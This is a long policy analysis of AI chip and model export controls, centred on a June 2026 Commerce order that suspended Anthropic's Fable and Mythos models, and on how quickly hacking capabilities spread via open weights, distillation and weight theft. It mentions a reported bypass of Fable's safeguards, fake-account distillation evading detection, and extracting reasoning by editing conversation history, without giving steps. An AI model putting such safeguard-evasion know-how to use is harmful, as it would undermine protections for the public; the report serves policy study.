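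That is a reason to sell China some chips, and the January 2026 rule lets the Bureau approve such sales, but whether they are justified depends on how many chips are sold. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), which examined the effects of sales at different volumes, notes that President Trump had refused to export a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip only a month earlier. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS estimate that the 50 percent cap would permit about 900,000 H200s. By Epoch AI's median figures, that many chips would increase China's computing power by almost half and exceed the estimated total from smuggling. Sales on that scale would be justified only if keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia were very valuable.

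On balance, the controls have probably made large-scale training in China slower and more expensive. The delay in months is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips, and the rules have changed almost every year.

Any fixed limit will also weaken with time. CNAS cites research finding that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. If that continues, 750 H100s will be able to train a model in November 2028 that would take 6,000 now. To keep its limit equally strict, the Bureau would have to cut it to about 94 chips by then, which is still enough to run three copies of Kimi K3.

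## What happened when the United States put an AI model under export control?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control directly who could use a finished AI model, which the chip rules do not do. Its order, which lasted eighteen days, required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) points out that before this order, American export controls had restricted AI chips but never a model itself.

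### From the executive order to the return of access

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI. It provided for a voluntary 30-day review of a new model's hacking abilities before release, and gave officials until 1 August to work out the details. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the order stated that it did not establish any licensing of models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards blocked help with hacking and sensitive biology. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought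 no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, when officials learned of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

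He did not order a general shutdown, but the requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It therefore disabled both models for all users and left its older models running.

Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). His letter did not mention Fable. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, according to DW, which cites a letter that Reuters saw.

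Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos returned only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic kept talking with the government about its other Glasswing partners, some of them foreign. Foreign organisations that had used Mythos to defend themselves were therefore still waiting for access after the export control ended.

### The legal grounds

The Commerce Department imposed this control through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It usually imposes export controls by publishing a rule that applies to everyone who sells the product. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds for the letter.

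One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It also describes a process of public notice and consultation between agencies. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asking whether he had followed that process.

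The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, the military-intelligence end-use rule. It allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern, but knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner. Concern about Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify restricting foreigners with no apparent connection to it, such as a law firm in Toronto.

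The department also had to treat the models as "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use another product. A jet engine blueprint easily fits this definition. Lutnick did not identify any product for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The AI Diffusion Rule had controlled only model weights, which a developer can send abroad as a file.

### Was remote access an export?

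A person who uses Fable receives its answers but never its weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that such access to software on a remote server was not an export, as long as the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the Bureau's website in June 2026, but Lutnick's letter treated access to the model as a "release" that needed a licence.

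Many in Congress seem to have shared the older view. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Bureau had argued for the bill, as WilmerHale points out, but the bill had still not become law in November. The Bureau's support for it makes the June order harder to defend, although an agency may ask for a clear statute to protect a power it thinks it already has.

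The government might have had a better case if it had relied on the model's answers rather than on access to the model. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer can be an export under existing law, because the rules on technical data depend on what the information contains. A working design for a missile guidance system is controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute put simple questions to models from four American developers, and every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, though nobody checked the answers by building anything from them.

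On that view, a developer exports something when its model gives a foreigner controlled information. This could justify requiring a licence for help with missile guidance, but hardly for help with a spreadsheet, and the June order covered both.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, which TechSpot describes as a San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It said every day without Fable made it less likely to survive. Legion has employees in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users.

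The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the department had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and to restore its access while the case continued.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left the court with no ban to suspend. No ruling appears to have been published since. Courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, although they sometimes continue if the government could easily reissue it. Whether remote access to a model is an export therefore remains unsettled.

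Anthropic has a separate case against the government. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The judge called the government's record for those actions "slim" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The case does not concern export law, but the dispute behind it led some people to doubt the official reason for the June order.

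### Why did the government act?

The government explained little in public. Anthropic says the letter of 12 June gave no details of the security concern. Two officials later commented on the controls without naming an enemy. Two weeks after the letter, a Commerce Department spokesman said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security". When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had made sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

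In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists three explanations that were circulating: the weakness in the safeguards, the quarrel with the Pentagon, and a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. Semafor also reported that officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too closely linked to China.

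According to a more alarming report, a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that the report has a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. The report is too weak to support any conclusion about the order.

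These explanations concern China, except for the dispute with the Pentagon and the weakness in the safeguards, which anyone might have used. Terrorists, North Korea and Iran do not appear in any of the documented reasons.

### Anthropic's objections and the case for acting

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It tested older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do what Fable had done in the report that alarmed officials. If that is right, Fable gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

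Anthropic had an obvious interest in these conclusions and ran the tests itself. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's own testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That is more persuasive, but it is still Anthropic's account of what the testers thought.

Security researchers complained that the order had taken a tool away from defenders. A group of them wrote to the government asking it to reverse the order, and at least one who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research, as Hoefer reports. A flaw has to be found before it can be repaired or exploited. Woodward and Rogoyski add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. The government seems to have accepted part of the complaint, since it first restored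 access to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

There was still a reasonable case for acting. Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable was the same model with safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could have given these abilities to anyone with an account. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls but concede that such a failure could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems. Officials could not be sure on 12 June how much the reported method unlocked.

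Hoefer argues that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is strongest for published weights, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable off at any time and did so within a day of the letter. But an attacker would have kept any flaws already found, and a rival developer would have kept any answers it had collected for training. A short suspension while experts examined the problem was therefore defensible. A restriction based on nationality is much harder to defend, because an American can exploit a weakness in the safeguards as easily as a foreigner.

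The government also never explained what standard it had applied. Hoefer describes two possibilities. Under the first, officials would restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The Diffusion Rule exempted models weaker than the best open-weight one for this reason. Under the second, they would restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. This broader standard is easier to apply, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do, but nearly every frontier model would meet it. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all the same way.

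### What did the order do against rogue actors?

The order kept Fable from everyone for eighteen days, including terrorists and hostile states. There is no public evidence that any of them had used the model in the three days before the order. The Iranian propagandists and hackers whom Anthropic later described used its less capable models, which the order did not cover. On 13 June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a response to the order, but Z.ai must have trained the model earlier, so the order changed at most the timing and advertising of the release.

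The order would have been less effective against terrorists if Anthropic had been able to follow it exactly. It applied equally to a British hospital and an Iranian intelligence officer, but left every American free to use the models. The man who used AI to help plan the Las Vegas explosion of January 2025 was a serving American soldier, so he would have kept his access.

Checking nationality is also difficult. An internet address suggests where a user is connecting from, but it doesn't establish their nationality, and a VPN can disguise the location. A company could demand identity documents, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. But a verified user can lend an account to someone else, and a business customer may connect the model to a product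 with thousands of users whom the developer never deals with. Document checks might stop a careless amateur, but they are unlikely to stop a state that routinely commits identity fraud, such as North Korea, whose remote workers have already passed job interviews under false identities.

Export law complicates the task further, because whether a licence is needed can depend on both the recipient's nationality and their location. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. In Just Security's example, sharing a piece of information with a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, even though sharing it with a South African in the United States requires one.

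Under the deemed-export rule, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign-national employees from working for two weeks on the models whose safeguards the government wanted the company to repair. According to Froman, these employees included some of the people who had created and maintained the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most of the engineers. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers have become American citizens.

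The order's most useful effect on rogue actors was probably a new safeguard that applies to Americans and foreigners alike. During the talks, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and to tell officials quickly about serious weaknesses in its safeguards. The licence requirement may have sped up these changes, but a law on testing new models could require them without cutting off foreign users.

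### Later use of the power

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI was following a government request, not a licence requirement, and called the arrangement a short-term step, though Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as an extension of the restrictions. After what had happened to Anthropic, a developer might hesitate to refuse such a request. No second licence order against a model appears to have become public by late November 2026.

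However, the Bureau still claims authority over remote access. It did so in its November rule on rented chips, without waiting for Congress. The rule lets the Bureau send individual companies is-informed letters about specified items. WilmerHale doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

Mayer Brown warns that the June letter's reasoning could apply to many other AI products that foreigners use over the internet, especially tools that look for software flaws. As a more predictable approach, the firm suggests that the Bureau identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control that applies to every developer.

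## Does a national lead delay access by terrorists and rogue states?

A national lead protects a country from terrorists only while they cannot get what its leading companies have. Current measurements suggest that AI models anyone can download match the leading models after a delay of roughly four to seven months. For much ordinary use there is no delay, because companies sell the public access to new models. Boko Haram was one of their customers. Whether a longer lead would lengthen the delay for downloadable models depends on how much their developers rely on copying the leading companies.

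### Cheaper training

The slowest way for a small group to get an AI capability is to wait until it can afford to train a model itself. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that training a model to a given ability keeps getting cheaper because chips perform more calculations per dollar over time and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Multiplying these two rates of improvement gives the rate at which the price falls.

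As the cost of training a model of a given ability falls, more organisations can afford one (the access effect). Every developer, including the leader, can also train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). Capabilities can therefore spread while the largest investors stay ahead.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and a small organisation can spend $1 million. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before the organisation can afford the run. If it falls by a factor of r each year, that takes log(1,000) ÷ log(r) years, which is 6.3 years at threefold a year and 3.9 years at sixfold. CNAS cites a halving every eight months, which is close to threefold a year. But estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year for better algorithms alone, and at sixtyfold the wait would be only 20 months.

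On this route, higher spending by the leader does delay the small organisation's access. If costs drop threefold a year and the leader spends $3 billion instead of $1 billion, the small organisation waits one more year for an equally good model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, and with the same threefold drop in costs, each year's best model would take about 8 to 14 months longer to reach the small organisation than the previous year's.

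The performance effect is only partly reassuring, because some dangerous abilities probably have a threshold. A group with a model good enough to help with a particular attack can carry out that attack even if the leader's models are by then far better.

### Open-weight models

Nobody has to wait six years for a model if a rich company trains it and publishes the weights. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. The first really capable open-weight model of this kind followed four months later.

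Epoch AI tracks the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months, or eight points on the index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The figure for any one model is rough. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's closed-weight Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

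For protection against rogue actors, a lead in harmful capabilities matters more than a lead in general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed-weight ones in hacking by comparing the release date of each new open-weight model with that of the closed-weight model that performed about as well. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

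The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that each tested one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on these tasks. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on these networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

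The open-weight models also cost less to run. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A group with little money could afford hundreds of attempts at DeepSeek's price.

Other measurements are broadly similar. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a hacking lag of six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. The methods differ too much to show whether the lag grew or shrank between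 July and October.

None of these figures applies to biology, and AISI warns against extending its results beyond hacking. The lag is also measured from a model's release, so a capability may exist for weeks or months beforehand while the company tests the model privately.

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, but American companies publish some too. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and it scores just below o3-mini, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had released six months earlier, on Epoch AI's index. A larger American lead over China would not delay open-weight releases by American companies.

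### The Kimi K3 tests

Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced on 16 July 2026, outperformed GLM-5.2 at hacking but was still well behind the best American models. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it before Moonshot published the weights. Their results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Testers told AI models about 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

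The other test was an attack on the simulated company network mentioned earlier. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5.

The network was an easy target. The attacker started with access to it, the designers had built in a path to follow, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The testers also ran only a few of their usual tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based entirely on the browser flaws.

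Ten attempts with one success are too few to estimate a success rate, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 65 percent of the time. But in a real network, the early failures might alert the defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found attacks by current models noisy and fairly easy to detect.

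The comparison probably overstates how much protection the American lead gives, because the testers ran the American models without some of their safeguards, which a criminal can't do with a commercial service. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests. For an attacker without special access, Kimi K3 may be more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

Moonshot has since released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence is unlikely to trouble a terrorist.

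### Learning from another model's answers

A developer can copy some of a stronger model's abilities without having its weights. The developer sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a method called distillation.

The results of training one model on another's answers depend on the size of the model being trained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares versions of the Chinese model Qwen2.5 trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the largest of these versions 72.6 percent and the smallest 28.9 percent. Epoch AI calculates that this kind of training may need only about 4 billion tokens of answers, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

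The practice is widespread in China. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, described in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that the practice had spread from research into industry. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributed more than 3.4 million of those to Moonshot AI.

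Whether Moonshot built Kimi K3 this way is in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable through an internal system that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. But *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers said the claim lacked evidence. Moonshot says the improvements came from changes to the model's design.

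Fable is unlikely to have played a large role in Kimi K3's training. Because of the June shutdown, the public had had access to Fable for only about 18 days in total when Kimi K3 came out. That may be enough time for some late adjustments, but hardly for the main training of such a large model. Kimi K3 could also have learned to call itself Claude from older Claude models, or from Claude's answers on the web.

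The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but badly at hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer who collects Claude's answers to train a model gets few examples of such help. If so, a company that blocks dangerous answers also makes it harder for developers to train other models on them. GLM-5.2 is a counterexample, because CAISI found it closer to the frontier in hacking than overall. The explanation is plausible for Kimi K3, but nobody has tested it.

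### Stolen weights and paid accounts

Theft could reduce the diffusion lag almost to nothing, since the thief gets a model that is already trained. Kimi K3's weights would fit on a single portable drive, and the weights of a stronger model might too. Barnett adds that nobody can verify that every copy of a model is gone, so a government could not be sure of undoing a theft.

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues (2024) identify 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. They define five levels of security, each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker. The attackers range from an amateur with a few days and about $1,000 to a leading state that makes the theft a top priority and may spend up to $1 billion. They thought protection against such a state would take years to develop and require the government's help. For the near term,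 they advised keeping the weights on a few closely guarded systems and giving fewer employees access.

Most terrorist groups would rank low on this scale, but North Korea would rank much higher, given its record of stealing from well-funded companies. A national lead does nothing to stop North Korea from stealing a model. It makes the theft more worthwhile, because a model a year ahead of its rivals is worth more than one a month ahead. Any public funding for a lead would therefore need to cover security as well.

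Paid access involves almost no delay, because a customer can use a new model on the day the company releases it. The Iranian users whom Anthropic caught needed only a foreign phone number and a VPN. Any delay comes entirely from the company's decisions about who may use the model and what the model will refuse. Anthropic created a delay when it limited Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations, and it could have done so whether its lead over Chinese developers was two months or two years.

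### How long are defenders exposed?

A simple model helps show when a lead is useful. Suppose defenders need D months after a capability first appears, for example to repair the flaws it can find, and the diffusion lag is g months. Defenders are then exposed for D − g months if D is greater than g, and otherwise not at all.

If D is 12 months, which is an assumption, and g is four to seven months, as AISI measured for hacking, defenders are exposed for five to eight months. Now suppose public investment brings the capability six months sooner. In the table, month 0 is when the capability would have appeared without the investment, so negative numbers are earlier dates.

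| Case | Leader has it | Rogue actors have it | Defences are ready | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra investment | 0 | 4 to 7 | 12 | 5 to 8 months |
| Leader six months sooner, followers copy it | −6 | −2 to 1 | 6 | 5 to 8 months |
| Leader six months sooner, followers gain half as much | −6 | 1 to 4 | 6 | 2 to 5 months |
| Leader six months sooner, followers advance independently | −6 | 4 to 7 | 6 | 0 to 2 months |
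| No extra investment, defenders take half as long | 0 | 4 to 7 | 6 | 0 to 2 months |

If followers copy the leader, the investment doesn't shorten the exposure and makes it start six months sooner. If followers would have reached the capability on the same date anyway, the lag grows by six months and most or all of the exposure disappears. Halving the time that defenders need reduces exposure as much as the best case for a national lead, and it works whether or not followers copy.

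The model leaves out a great deal, including differences in how quickly defenders finish. A large bank will repair its software long before a small hospital does. It also assumes that defenders start work as soon as the capability appears, which they can't do if they don't know about it. But it does show that the argument's third premise depends on how much followers gain when the leader moves ahead.

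### Do followers depend on the leader?

There is good evidence that followers learn from leaders, and knowing that something works can save a follower a lot of time. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several developers had their own within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team came close to reproducing it despite limited public information.

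Recent problems at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot, also suggest dependence on American technology. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in late November that American measures were threatening their work. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) says that Anthropic made distillation harder in October, partly by preventing users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

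Relying on unnamed sources, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the model was late and might not appear until 2027. The rule on rented chips took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain much of the delay before that date. The limits on distillation might explain it, but so could ordinary technical problems.

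Chinese developers also do a lot of their own research. DeepSeek invented training methods that other companies now use. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more of their compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could simply copy the results. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make up for part of a tenfold disadvantage in compute, but probably not all of it. It adds that American companies can learn from Chinese ones, especially when the Chinese companies publish their models.

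The general lag has stayed at three or four months since 2025. This could be because followers copy each advance soon after it appears, or because their compute has grown about as fast as the leaders', so they advance at about the same speed. Epoch AI leans towards the second explanation and expects the lag to grow if American companies build data centres faster than Chinese companies can get chips.

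The lag may therefore depend more on access to chips than on when an American company reaches a new capability. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. A capability that Moonshot develops just after one release isn't available until the next, so the longer interval would add about three months to the lag on average. In the example with D at 12 months, this would reduce the exposure from between five and eight months to between two and five.

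That delay would come from denying chips to Moonshot, without any extra American investment in AI. It is also a best case, because another developer might publish an equally good model in the meantime. The new rule does not cut off all overseas computing. Kyle Chan, a Brookings analyst whom Lin interviewed, expects it to affect large training runs for new flagship models more than smaller updates. Other analysts think Huawei's chips could fill part of the gap by 2027.

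So followers seem to depend partly on the leader. Extending the national lead by six months would probably delay rogue actors by less than six months, and by very little if answers from the leader's models are easy to collect or the weights are easy to steal. A company can reduce copying by keeping its best model private or limiting it to selected customers, but it then gives up much of the revenue that pays for the lead.

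### Using the lag to prepare

The first developers to reach an AI capability are few and well funded, so there is a period before it becomes widely available. Toner (2025), a former OpenAI board member who works on technology policy at Georgetown University, calls this period an adaptation buffer. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that governments should use it to prepare for the capability to spread instead of trying to stop it from spreading. As a capability gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep it from everyone has to control smaller and smaller amounts of computing power and watch more and more people, which she thinks would become very intrusive and eventually fail.

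On this view, a lead is useful mainly as a warning. A government that tests the newest models learns what criminals may be able to do months later, and can tell software companies, hospitals and laboratories what to prepare for. AISI similarly describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed-weight models to prepare.

A lot can go wrong in that time, for example in software. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 used such fixes to work out the original flaws and build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who finds a flaw with a frontier model and publishes the fix may therefore help an attacker who uses an open-weight model. Getting updates to users faster would help, but a lead over China, however large, would not speed up those updates.

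Toner's approach is harder to apply to biology. A company can fix a program in days or weeks, but developing a vaccine or replacing the ventilation in public buildings can take years. If D is five years and g is six months, even a perfectly timed warning leaves people exposed for four and a half years. The case for delaying access, for example by banning open-weight virology models as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, is therefore stronger in biology than for most hacking tools, provided that such models would give terrorists substantial help.

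Barnett goes further and argues that governments should remain able to stop anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a government can find and monitor that many. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to look for setups as small as three servers, which are enough to hold Kimi K3.

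## Are defenders safer when advanced AI is restricted or when it is spread?

Defenders benefit from getting a powerful model before attackers do, but only if they use the time to fix the flaws they find. In 2026 they found software flaws much faster than they fixed them. For hacking, the evidence supports a short period of restricted access followed by wide access. The case for lasting restrictions is stronger for biology, where defences take much longer to build.

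### What attackers and defenders gain from the same model

A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals exploit them and developers fix them. Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence–defence balance. Many think hacking favours attackers, because they need only one way in while defenders have to guard everything. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argued that AI had traditionally helped defenders, by letting them work at a larger scale and respond to attacks in real time, but that newer models might help attackers more.

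Rebecca Slayton argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that no single balance between attack and defence applies to all hacking, because each side's costs depend on how complex its goals are and how well its organisation manages complicated technology. Attackers often appear to have the advantage because they have simpler goals and their victims manage their systems badly.

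Her main example was Stuxnet, the malware the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iranian centrifuges. According to *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, the Belfer Center's summary of her research, it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers had to learn exactly how the centrifuges worked, and engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, called Stuxnet a likely outlier but agreed that the skill of security professionals matters most.

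If Slayton is right, AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders mainly by making skill easier to obtain. A small group of attackers without an expert programmer could gain a lot, and so could a software company with a good security team. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2025 Google's AI system Big Sleep found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and that developers repaired it before anyone exploited it. Only attackers had known about the flaw. But a small hospital with no security staff gains little from a model that nobody there has time to use.

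Attackers can also use a flaw as soon as they have a working method, whereas a developer has to confirm the flaw, write a repair (a patch), test it and get users to install it.

### When both sides find more flaws

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender misses a share (N − D) ÷ N of all flaws, so on average the attacker knows of A × (N − D) ÷ N flaws that the defender doesn't.

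Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. The table applies their formula to a program with ten flaws but counts a flaw as closed only once the defender has repaired it. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Attacker finds | Defender repairs | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a weak model | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Both have a better model | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
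| Both have a very good model | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Only the defender has a very good model | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Both have a very good model, but the defender is slow to repair | 8 | 2 | 6.4 |

When both sides improve equally, the attacker benefits until each side finds half the flaws. After that the defender benefits, because few flaws are left to find. Early access for the defender gives the best result in the table, 0.4 usable flaws, but it gives the worst if the defender has repaired only two flaws by the time the attacker gets the same model.

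The formula assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which is unrealistic. Woodward and Rogoyski note that people with little programming experience now write software with AI, and that some of it ends up in company systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run if they could find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared.

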